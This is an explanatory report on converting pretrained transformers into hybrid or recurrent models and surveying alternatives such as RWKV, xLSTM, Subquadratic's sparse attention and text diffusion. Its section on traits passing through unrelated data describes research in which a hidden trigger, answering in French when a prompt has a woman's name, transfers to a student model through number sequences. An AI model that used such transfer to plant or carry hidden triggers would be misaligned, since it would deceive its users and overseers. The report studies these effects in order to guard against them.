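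A trained transformer probably already does its retrieval in particular layers, so converting those layers does the most damage. A hybrid pretrained from scratch can develop retrieval wherever it has attention. After MiniMax's attempts to modify M2 failed, Sun similarly suspected that a model's retrieval heads can hardly be rearranged once they have formed.

Li and colleagues report that choosing the layers takes 5 to 6 billion tokens, several times as many as the final conversion. A competing search method used 50 billion.

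### What short tests missed

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) retested earlier conversions on long texts and mathematics and found severe losses in performance. Goldstein and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter RWKV model found almost none of the facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while the original transformer found all of them. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the converted model scored 27.4 and the original 91.9. Raje and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Goldstein and colleagues had also reported weaknesses on long and complex tasks.

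Some of the converted models repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated prose. Raje and colleagues attribute this to the way the models were trained to imitate. During training, a converted model processes text from a fixed collection, but in use it processes its own output. One wrong token changes the recurrent state, which affects every later token, and the model was not trained to recover from such errors.

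To fix this, they add a training stage in which the converted model writes the text and the original supplies the target probabilities for each token. Nvidia trained Ultra on its specialised teachers in a similar way. Raje and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, keeping every fourth attention layer and replacing the other 27 with gated DeltaNet. After 400 million tokens of this training, the model solved 33.3% of the problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Versions trained on fixed text solved about 17%.

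After training on 2 billion tokens, the converted model found every hidden fact in nearly all the retrieval tests. It scored 92.0 on MATH-500, compared with the original's 96.4. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, where it scored 52.5 and the original scored 73.8. On common-sense tests, it kept 87% of the original's performance.

| Original model | Method | Attention layers kept | New training tokens | Share of original's pretraining | Original and converted scores |
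|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Half | 20 billion | Under 0.2% | MMLU: 63.9, 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Goldstein and colleagues | None | 0.7 billion | Under 0.005% | MMLU: 83.4, 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | A quarter | About 6 billion, including layer selection | Under 0.05% | RULER: 94.5, 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Raje and colleagues | A quarter | 3 billion | About 0.008% | MATH-500: 96.4, 92.0 |

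The share for Llama 3 assumes that Meta used at least ten trillion tokens, which Goldstein and colleagues describe as common for leading models.

### The attraction for a small laboratory

A team that wins €3 million in the first stage of SPRIND's contest could pay for more than a thousand conversions at the cost given by Goldstein and colleagues. Within days, it could have a working model with its own sequence layer and show investors scores that a small model pretrained on the same budget probably couldn't reach.

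Conversion also helps researchers compare hybrid designs. In *Priming*, a paper from Amazon's cloud division, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost of pretraining has confined most work on large hybrids to a narrow range of designs. They converted Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Converting the smaller one took fewer than 150 billion tokens, while the original was trained on 36 trillion. This let them compare three recurrent layers while keeping the original model, data and layer ratio the same. Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2 on long reasoning tasks, and a newer layer, Gated KalmaNet, beat both.

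The best 32-billion-parameter hybrid outscored the original transformer by an average of 3.8 points across reasoning tests. But when the original received the same further training, the hybrid scored within about 1% of it. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from the extra training rather than the new layer.

A funder could reasonably use conversion to screen new layers before paying to pretrain the best one. But a laboratory that converts models and doesn't pretrain its own still needs established developers to keep publishing good weights. It may also need their permission. Alibaba's licence for Qwen, for example, still applies to Goldstein and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter conversions.

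### Knowledge, errors and refusals

A converted model can keep the original's faults and add new ones. Suppose the original fails on 10% of cases, and the converted model repeats all of those failures and fails on another 5% because its memory is worse. The two models then fail together on 10% of cases, compared with 1.5% if their failures were independent. They share all of the original's mistakes, so using the converted model to check the original would catch none of them.

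How close real conversions come to this is unknown, because no known published study measures how often a converted model and its original give the same wrong answers. Researchers compare total scores instead. Based on Raje and colleagues' MATH-500 scores, Qwen3-4B misses about 18 of the 500 problems and the converted model about 40. The two models could share all 18 failures or none. If they failed independently, they would be expected to share only one or two.

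In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) converted Llama, Qwen and Olmo models to a hybrid of sliding-window attention and xLSTM, another recurrent design. They used a stricter measure, counting the benchmarks on which each converted model matched or beat its original, within a set tolerance. This shows whether a converted model can replace the original but, like the earlier measure, not whether the two miss the same questions.

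Wang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, provide some indirect evidence about errors in converted models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42.7. A version that had half of its attention layers replaced by Mamba-2 and learned from the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 40.3, rising to 50.2 after preference training. The conversion seems to have left the model about as prone to misconceptions as before, while further post-training changed it more. A laboratory can therefore move a converted model away from its original, but this takes deliberate further training.

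Whether a converted model will still refuse harmful requests is harder to predict. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the weights behind a model's refusals are mainly in its token-by-token networks, which conversion keeps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that these networks produce the refusal partly in response to a signal from the attention layers that the request is harmful. A converted model would then keep most of what it needs to refuse, but would refuse less reliably if its new layers passed on a weaker signal. This is an inference, since neither study concerns converted models. Published tests of converted models' refusals are as hard to find as tests of shared errors. The general web text that Goldstein and colleagues used for conversion probably contains few examples that would restore any lost reliability.

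### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025, in experiments on what they called subliminal learning, that choosing harmless text for the conversion may not keep out the original model's unwanted traits. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a model to be obsessed with an animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which never mentioned the animal, it sometimes developed the same preference. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

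Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. In a toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, the answer on the number task is a + b and the liking for owls is a. Raising the teacher's a to 1 also raises its answer on the number task to 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and trains in small steps to give the same answer will raise both weights equally and end at (0.5, 0.5), so it picks up half of the teacher's liking for owls from the number task alone. If the student's answer on the number task depended on other weights, the same training would leave a at 0.

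Later experiments complicated this account. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students trained on numbers from a teacher showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control model did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as in most conversions, pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage.

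Tang and colleagues also challenge the idea that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. They saw the effect when they trained all the weights, as most conversions do at some stage.

More complicated behaviour can be passed on in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it generate number sequences. After training on those numbers, a student model with the same base answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. If an incumbent's model had a hidden trigger like this, a model derived from it might inherit the trigger even if every example of it were removed from the training text.

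None of these studies used a converted model as the student, so applying their results to conversion is an inference. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking student had mostly recurrent layers, like other Qwen3.5 models, but so did its teacher. A converted model can also inherit traits more directly, through the weights copied from the original transformer, so subliminal learning would matter more after conversion. If a laboratory trained an unwanted trait out of its converted model and then used the original to write more training data, the trait might return even if the text looked harmless, though the changed layers could weaken this effect.

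Researchers could test this by giving Qwen2.5-7B an unusual preference, converting it using text unrelated to that preference, and comparing the result with a conversion of the unmodified model. Based on Goldstein and colleagues' timings, each conversion would take about seven hours on one machine with eight processors.

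## Alternatives that have stayed outside the leading models

Mamba, gated DeltaNet, Lightning Attention and Kimi Delta Attention were all absorbed into large developers' models, but these examples don't show how often absorption happens, because they leave out the designs that stayed separate. RWKV, a recurrent architecture with no attention, has stayed separate since 2020. xLSTM, another recurrent design, has also stayed separate, as have the models from the companies Liquid AI and Subquadratic, which use unusual sequence layers. Start-ups and Google have developed text diffusion models, which don't write from left to right.

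### RWKV

A developer known as BlinkDL started RWKV in 2020. The letters stand for receptance, weight, key and value, as RWKV explains. Receptance does roughly the job of a query, and the weight is a decay rate. The current version, RWKV-7, dates from March 2025 and uses a more flexible form of the delta rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(Dₜ − κₜ(aₜ ⊙ κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Dₜ holds a decay rate for each channel, as in Kimi Delta Attention. κₜ (kappa) is the key under which the layer erases, aₜ sets how strongly it erases in each channel, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer computes κₜ and kₜ from the same vector but scales their channels differently, so it can write under a different key from the one it erases under. Suppose a table holds (4, 2) and there is no decay. If the layer erases fully under (1, 0), the table becomes (0, 2). Storing 5 under (1, 1) then gives (5, 7).

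*The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to attention, rated RWKV-7 the best of the recurrent designs. RWKV-7 needs very little memory for the text it has read. A 7.2-billion-parameter model that RWKV released in August 2026 has 32 layers, each with 64 tables of 64 × 64 numbers. In 16-bit form, the tables take up 16 MiB in total, however long the text is. A transformer with 32 attention layers typically stores 128 KiB per token, so it exceeds 16 MiB after 128 tokens.

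The largest RWKV-7 model has 13.3 billion parameters, about 1/200 of Kimi K3's total. RWKV compares a version from November 2025 with transformers of similar size on how far each can compress recent text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 takes up 3 bits, so better predictions produce smaller files and lower scores:

| Text | RWKV-7 (13.3 billion) | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
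| English fan fiction | 9.85 | 10.57 |
| BBC news | 8.20 | 8.45 |
| English Wikipedia | 7.64 | 7.94 |
| Computer science papers | 7.11 | 7.00 |
| Physics papers | 7.38 | 7.21 |
| C++ code | 4.03 | 3.44 |
| Python code | 3.89 | 3.31 |
| Average | 6.84 | 6.85 |

The averages are almost identical, but RWKV-7 did better on stories and news and clearly worse on code. Different training data could easily explain this. RWKV-7 may also have had a small advantage because Alibaba released the Qwen model about seven months earlier, so some of the test text could have been in RWKV-7's training data but not in Qwen's.

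The gap is wider in mathematics. The 13.3-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 on MATH-500, while Qwen3-4B, with less than a third as many parameters, scored 96.4 in Raje and colleagues' tests. The test conditions may have differed, but the gap is nearly 20 points. RWKV's published scores on the long-text test RULER are for the previous version, RWKV-6, which has no delta rule. On RULER's hardest task of finding one key among many similar ones, a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-6 scored 1.3, compared with 60.0 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. RWKV-7 should do better, but a large developer would want evidence before giving up attention altogether. RWKV has probably stayed outside the leading models mainly because its scores are lower.

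### How independent RWKV is

RWKV doesn't depend on an established model for its starting weights. The four RWKV-7 models of March 2025, with up to 2.9 billion parameters, began from the project's own RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *RWKV* page lists no outside base model for the 13.3-billion-parameter version. Goldstein and colleagues' RWKV models, by contrast, began as Qwen transformers. RWKV also has its own tokenizer, with 65,536 entries.

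Less is known about RWKV's training data. For the March 2025 models, the project assembled 3.1 trillion tokens of publicly available text, which surely overlaps with what other developers use. The August 2026 model was also trained on synthetic, instruction, chat and reasoning data, and its model card doesn't name the models that generated any of it. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the project lists some of its datasets but doesn't explain how it used them. If a large share of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek or Qwen, RWKV could have learned their mistakes even without sharing any layers with them.

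Anyone who wanted to use RWKV to check a leading model would also have to test RWKV first. Its model card includes no evaluation of safety, bias or factual accuracy, and according to the card, the release isn't a claim that the model is safety-aligned.

### Ideas that may have spread from RWKV

RWKV-8, the version in development, includes a component called DeepEmbed. It stores a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary and looks it up whenever that token appears, which adds knowledge to the model with little extra computation. DeepSeek's paper *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which adds a related kind of lookup memory to transformers, cites DeepEmbed. Alibaba's Flash-Next also has lookup tables, for sequences of two and three tokens.

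DeepSeek cites RWKV but may have drawn the idea from other work, since the same bibliography includes N-Grammer, a 2022 method for giving transformers information about short sequences of tokens. Kimi Delta Attention also resembles RWKV-7, which had combined a delta rule with separate decay rates seven months earlier. However, some of Moonshot's researchers had already helped develop gated DeltaNet and could have reached the same design from there. RWKV may have influenced the leading models in both cases, while its own models stayed separate.

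RWKV is still active. HaloWang's *RWKV Weights* offers files for running versions dated 30 September 2026 on personal devices. The project publishes its weights under a permissive licence and, according to its blog's *Sitemap*, has joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

It is hard to tell how many people use RWKV. Hugging Face did not track downloads of the main weights when BlinkDL published them in *RWKV7-G1 "GooseOne" pure RNN reasoning model*. A headline on the project's blog says that RWKV.cpp, a program for running the models, was "shipping to 1.5 billion systems worldwide". Even if that number is right, most owners of those systems may never have used the program.

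### xLSTM and Liquid AI

xLSTM updates a recurrent network from 1997, the long short-term memory (LSTM). As Fichtl and colleagues describe, it has two kinds of layer. One keeps single numbers in memory and is better at tracking a changing state. The other keeps a table, which holds more information and lets processors work on many tokens in parallel:

Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here fₜ sets how much of the old table the layer keeps, and iₜ sets how strongly it writes. Because iₜ is an exponential, it can be much larger than 1, so one important token can outweigh everything already stored. The layer divides its output by a running total to keep the values from growing too large.

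Apart from the exponential, xLSTM's update is close to Mamba-2's. A company that already uses Mamba-2 or gated DeltaNet would gain little by switching to xLSTM, which may help explain why no leading model uses it. Some xLSTM models also derive from transformers. Hauzenberger and colleagues' xLSTM hybrids, for example, started as Llama, Qwen and Olmo models.

Liquid AI focuses on models for phones, laptops and other devices with little memory. The design of its LFM2 models came, with slight changes, from an automated search called STAR. The search starts with many candidate designs, scores them on targets such as cache size, prediction accuracy and delay on a particular device, and combines the best into new candidates. LFM2 mostly uses short convolutions, which are layers where each token takes in information from only a few tokens just before it. It also uses some attention to bring in information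 from further back.

The best design for a phone with one user can differ from the best design for a data centre that serves thousands of people at once. Liquid AI can therefore succeed without matching the largest models, and the developers of those models can ignore its layers without losing much. This makes it easier for Liquid AI to stay separate than for RWKV. But a phone-sized model would be a limited replacement for a leading model with a dangerous flaw, and LFM2 could share flaws with transformers because it also uses attention layers.

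### Subquadratic's sparse attention

Subquadratic launched in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). The company builds its language models around a layer called Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA). Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) explains that, for each query, the layer selects earlier tokens by their content and applies ordinary attention only to those.

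Subquadratic says that the work of SSA's selection grows only in proportion to the text's length, whereas the total work of the indexers that DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax use grows with the square of the length. If so, the average work per token stays the same however long the text is, so SSA has to rule out most of the text without scoring it. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* doesn't disclose how SSA does this, so outsiders can't work out which tokens it is likely to miss.

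Their figures do reveal roughly how much it reads. They report that SSA reduces attention computation 64.5-fold at a million tokens and attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million. Both figures fit a layer that selects about 16,384 tokens for each query:

1,048,576 ÷ 16,384 = 64

16,384 ÷ 12,582,912 ≈ 0.13%

Alibaba's and MiniMax's sparse layers read about 2,048 tokens, while SSA reads eight times as many. Some of SSA's accuracy may therefore come from reading more tokens rather than from choosing them better. The company behind SSA says it set the number of tokens cautiously and could probably reduce it.

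Ramirez and colleagues calculate that when both select the same number of tokens, DeepSeek's sparse layer needs 17 times as much computation as SSA at a million tokens, but only 3.2 times as much at 128,000. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, said the businesses the company has worked with typically limit themselves to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). Large developers may not need SSA yet, since DeepSeek's V4 models already accept a million tokens using DeepSeek's own methods (Hugging Face, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

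### Another developer's weights

Subquadratic offered SubQ 1.1 Small to selected partners in June. Ramirez and colleagues write that they took an existing open-weight model, replaced its attention with SSA and trained it further. Another developer had therefore already done most of the pretraining, which Subquadratic's May description of SSA presented as the stage that gives its model basic language ability. Ramirez and colleagues don't name the original model. It could process 262,000 tokens, but that isn't enough to identify it, because several open models, including Qwen3-Next, can do the same.

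The further pretraining was much longer than in most conversions. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports roughly a trillion tokens of books, long documents and code, while Goldstein and colleagues used 0.7 billion tokens to convert their largest model. The model has therefore probably moved further from its original, but if the original was trained on, say, 20 trillion tokens, this would add only 5%. Early versions got better at retrieval but worse at questions that required knowledge, so Subquadratic added training phases to restore what they had lost. Such training is likely to preserve many of the original's errors too. The tokenizer is probably also the original's, because the copied weights depend on it.

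Subquadratic reports that its model, SubQ 1.1 Small, found 49 of 50 facts hidden in texts of 12 million tokens. That is impressive for a model trained on texts of at most 2 million tokens, but finding one hidden fact is among the easiest long-text tasks. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 85.4, compared with 93.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Subquadratic says that Appen, an outside data company, verified the results.

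Savant followed on 2 December and accepts 4 million tokens. These scores come from Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026):

| Test | Savant | Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 90.5 |
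| Fin-RATE (financial analysis) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 46.4 |

Neither rival is its developer's strongest model. Savant's main attraction is its price. Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the prices it lists for Sonnet 5.5. The company names two customers on its website, the design tool Pen.dev and the business intelligence company CRED, and Dotson mentions 20 design partners.

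It isn't clear whether Savant also began from someone else's weights. The company says that SSA is trainable from the start, unlike sparsity added to an already trained model, but such a layer can still go into a converted model. Subquadratic is a separate business with its own investors and customers, but at least one of its models inherited most of its pretraining from an unnamed developer. If that developer's models share a flaw with their competitors', SubQ 1.1 Small could easily have it too.

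### Text diffusion, from start-ups and from Google

A text diffusion model learns to fill in gaps. In the common version, training picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, with the loss

−(1/t) Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and dividing by t compensates for having fewer of them when t is small. To write an answer, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills in some at each step until none are left.

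In Raschka's example, a diffusion model might produce a 2,000-token answer in 64 steps, while an ordinary model would take 2,000. This saves time rather than computation, although Raschka calls it computationally more efficient. If each diffusion step processes all 2,000 positions, the 64 steps require 128,000 token computations, whereas an ordinary model with a KV cache needs about 2,000. The diffusion model can still finish sooner because a processor can work on thousands of positions at once, and generating one token at a time leaves much of it idle.

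Most text diffusion models are still transformers. They change how a model learns and writes, but unlike RWKV, they keep attention as the sequence layer. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025, uses the design of Meta's Llama 3, except that each token can also attend to later tokens. Its developers trained it from scratch. LLaDA might avoid weaknesses that come from always writing left to right, but it probably shares any weakness in attention.

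The American start-up Inception launched its Mercury diffusion models in 2025. In May of that year, Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion. Google already had the researchers and computing power to pursue the idea itself, so it didn't have to wait for a start-up to succeed and then copy or buy it. A funder who backs a text diffusion start-up gets a second developer, with its own choices of data and tests, only if the start-up can survive competition from Google. Gemini Diffusion may generate text differently from Google's other models, but Google still chooses its training data.

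### Why absorbed designs are a biased sample

Testing whether success leads to absorption requires comparing how often successful and unsuccessful alternatives end up in leading models. Suppose ten of 20 alternatives succeed on their own, and large developers adopt six of those ten and six of the other ten. Someone who studied only the 12 adopted designs would find that all of them were absorbed, even though success made no difference to the odds of adoption.

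If success means being used in a leading model, it is true by definition that successful alternatives get absorbed. By that measure, Gated DeltaNet went from a promising layer in academic papers to a success when Alibaba built it into Qwen3-Next. A fairer test would use another measure, such as users, revenue or results against a transformer trained on the same data.

By those measures, RWKV is weak evidence either way, because it hasn't yet matched the leading transformers and large developers have had little reason to adopt the whole design. Liquid AI is a better candidate for success without absorption, but the largest models don't compete directly in its market. Subquadratic comes closest to the leading models by its own figures, but it launched only seven months before Savant, and absorption can take longer than that. Nvidia released its first large Mamba hybrids 16 months after Gu and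 Dao published Mamba, and the delta rule for linear attention took more than four years to reach Alibaba's models. Some projects that are still separate in December 2026 may not have existed long enough to be absorbed.

RWKV and Subquadratic are visible because they are still releasing models. Projects that ran out of money before anyone adopted their ideas leave less of a record, so a list of surviving outsiders makes staying independent look easier than it is.

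Secrecy may also delay the adoption of alternatives. Gated DeltaNet was public when Alibaba adopted it, but a developer that wanted SSA would have to reinvent the selection method, license it or buy the company. Public funders could remove that obstacle by requiring grantees to publish their methods.

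## Do hybrid and recurrent models learn and fail differently from transformers?

An alternative to the transformer is useful as a hedge only if it succeeds on cases where transformers fail, whether it stays separate or is merged into a leading model. A few research groups have trained different designs on the same text and compared what the models represent internally or which words they predict next. The evidence on whether models give the same wrong answers comes from large collections of models that differ in many ways at once.

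### Features inside Mamba and a transformer

Researchers can compare the insides of two models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a token's vector x as a combination of features, most of which are inactive at any one time:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is what the feature adds to the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as digits or a particular word ending.

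*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a Mamba with 130 million parameters and to Pythia, a transformer with 160 million. Both had learned from the same public text collection and used the same tokenizer. The researchers ran a million tokens through each model. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose strength rose and fell most closely with it, and recorded the correlation. They repeated the search in a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. As a further check, they trained new autoencoders on the original Pythia.

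| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

The last row shows that the method isn't perfectly repeatable even on one model. Retraining the transformer lowers the correlation by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by 0.02 more. By this measure, two separately trained transformers differ almost as much as a transformer and a Mamba model do. The results with RWKV were similar.

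The comparison may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because the search had more candidates in Mamba than in the second Pythia model, and so more chances of finding a close match. The researchers fitted 24,576 features to each layer, and Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search covered about 590,000 features in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia.

Simple features also matched better than complex ones, which the average doesn't show. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but these mostly responded to single items such as a punctuation mark. Features with broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the drop isn't specific to Mamba. Still, if a dangerous tendency has its own feature, that feature is more likely to be complex, and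 the evidence for similarity is weaker for complex features.

Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba continues repeated sequences much as a transformer does with its induction heads, except that Mamba tends to write a token's information into its state one position late, when it processes the next token. Two models can therefore behave alike but depend on slightly different steps, any of which could fail separately.

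### A claim of near-total correspondence

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported a much stronger result. They found that 99.98% of the features in a 130-million-parameter Mamba had a strongly aligned counterpart in a 70-million-parameter Pythia. They compared one middle layer from each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, using this measure of overlap:

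J = tokens on which both features are active ÷ tokens on which at least one is active

A feature counted as aligned if its best match had a J above 0.35, and the highest J in the study was 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, they share about 580 of those tokens at a J of 0.41 and about 520 at a J of 0.35. Even the best-matched features were therefore active on different tokens much of the time.

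Some of this overlap could be chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction f of tokens, their expected J is f ÷ (2 − f), which reaches 0.35 when f is about 0.52. A sparse autoencoder's features should be active far less often than that, but the paper doesn't report how often these were. It also counts a feature as active at any strength above zero.

Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cut-offs after seeing the distribution, and they acknowledge having no baseline for chance matches. They also fitted 32,768 features to Pythia and only 12,288 to Mamba, which made a match easier to find. They did not compare Pythia with a second Pythia model, so the 99.98% figure adds almost nothing to the 2024 result.

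Only three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in a Spanish film title, while its nearest Pythia match responded to line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed memory forces unrelated details to share a feature, but giving Mamba's autoencoder fewer features could have the same effect.

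### Predictions from models trained on identical text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of transformers, Mamba models and RWKV-4 models. They trained six of each, all with between 130 and 169 million parameters. For each random seed, they trained the three designs on the same sequences in the same order, about 2.1 billion tokens in all. They then recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to about 78,000 words, each in a sentence that was not in the training data.

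From step 80 of 4,000, 2% of the way through training, the correlation between models' predictions was at least 0.93, whether or not the models had the same architecture. All three architectures went through the same stages, first learning which words are common, then which words tend to follow one another, over longer and longer sequences. For most of training, three simple measures explained at least half the variation in the predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

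Some of this agreement is inevitable, since any competent model expects "the" more often than a rare noun. A correlation of 0.93 also leaves about 14% of the variation in one model's predictions unexplained by the other's (1 − 0.93²), and a rare but serious failure could easily be in that 14%. Michaelov and colleagues caution that larger models might develop differently. Their experiment is good evidence that the three designs learn the basics of English in much the same way, but it hardly tests where a recurrent model should struggle, because it used single sentences, which put little strain on a fixed-size memory.

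### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The most closely matched comparison at a larger scale comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid to resemble Ai2's transformer Olmo 3 as closely as they could. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, which make up three-quarters of its layers, with gated DeltaNet and keeps the rest. The match isn't exact, because the hybrid has slightly more parameters (7.0 billion versus 6.8 billion) and a few different training settings.

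Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table gives average scores after the main pretraining run and after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected text:

| Type of test | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
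| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Open-ended questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid was behind on code and open-ended questions after pretraining, but ahead on both after mid-training. One set of scores may therefore not reflect lasting strengths and weaknesses.

The experiments also help explain why the hybrid's lead was large in Alibaba's matched test and tiny in Nvidia's, which used about 30 times as many tokens. Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models, with between 60 million and about a billion parameters, and fitted their loss to a standard formula:

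L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. With α and β both fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. For the last term to be equal, the transformer needs

(94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens, however long the training lasts. But the difference in loss that comes from this term, (94.9 − 83.7) ÷ D^0.22, falls from 0.030 at Alibaba's 480 billion tokens to 0.014 at Nvidia's 15 trillion. A hybrid could thus keep the same proportional saving in data while its lead in scores shrinks. The fit comes from small models with gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia used Mamba-2, so this is only a partial explanation.

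The choice of recurrent layer also affects how well a hybrid predicts text. At a billion parameters, the transformer needed 0.682 bits to encode each byte of test text (lower is better), a 3:1 hybrid with gated DeltaNet needed 0.669, and a 3:1 hybrid with Mamba-2 needed 0.698. Gated DeltaNet with no attention needed 0.677, slightly fewer than the transformer.

On the long-text test RULER, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to handle longer texts. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 did better, scoring 95.8 to the hybrid's 92.8. The released hybrid scores 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, but it also drops explicit position signals, and the paper doesn't report a result for Olmo 3 with that change.

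None of this shows that the two models make different mistakes. The hybrid learns from fewer tokens, but it may just be learning the same things sooner, including any errors in the training text.

### Which words each model predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked at the same pair one token at a time. They used books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python code and web pages, among other texts. For each token, they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's:

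gap = log(hybrid's probability) − log(transformer's probability)

The hybrid typically gave the token that came next a higher probability than the transformer did, by about 3.9% for content words such as nouns and verbs (an average gap of 0.0384 in log probability) and about 2.4% for function words such as "of" (an average gap of 0.0238).

The hybrid's lead was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in every type of text. It almost disappeared when the text was repeating a long earlier sequence, so the model only had to copy the next token.

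The researchers then wrote artificial tests that put 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the answer. The hybrid was better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person introduced earlier by role, and at remembering which of two people or things had a certain property. At some distances, the transformer did worse than chance on the property test. But at every distance, the transformer was better at closing an open bracket. All of these tasks depend on something earlier in the text, so the length of the gap can't explain why each model did better on different ones. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of a situation as it develops, while attention helps it find something already in the text.

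Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with a billion parameters. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss. The recurrent model did better on content words that weren't repeats, but its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the other two models' on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. The paper concludes that a single average is too coarse for comparing architectures.

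Two models with almost the same data and average loss had different strengths, which is good evidence for the hedge. The hybrid is weaker evidence because it keeps enough attention to copy about as well as a transformer, so it lacks one of the purely recurrent model's differences.

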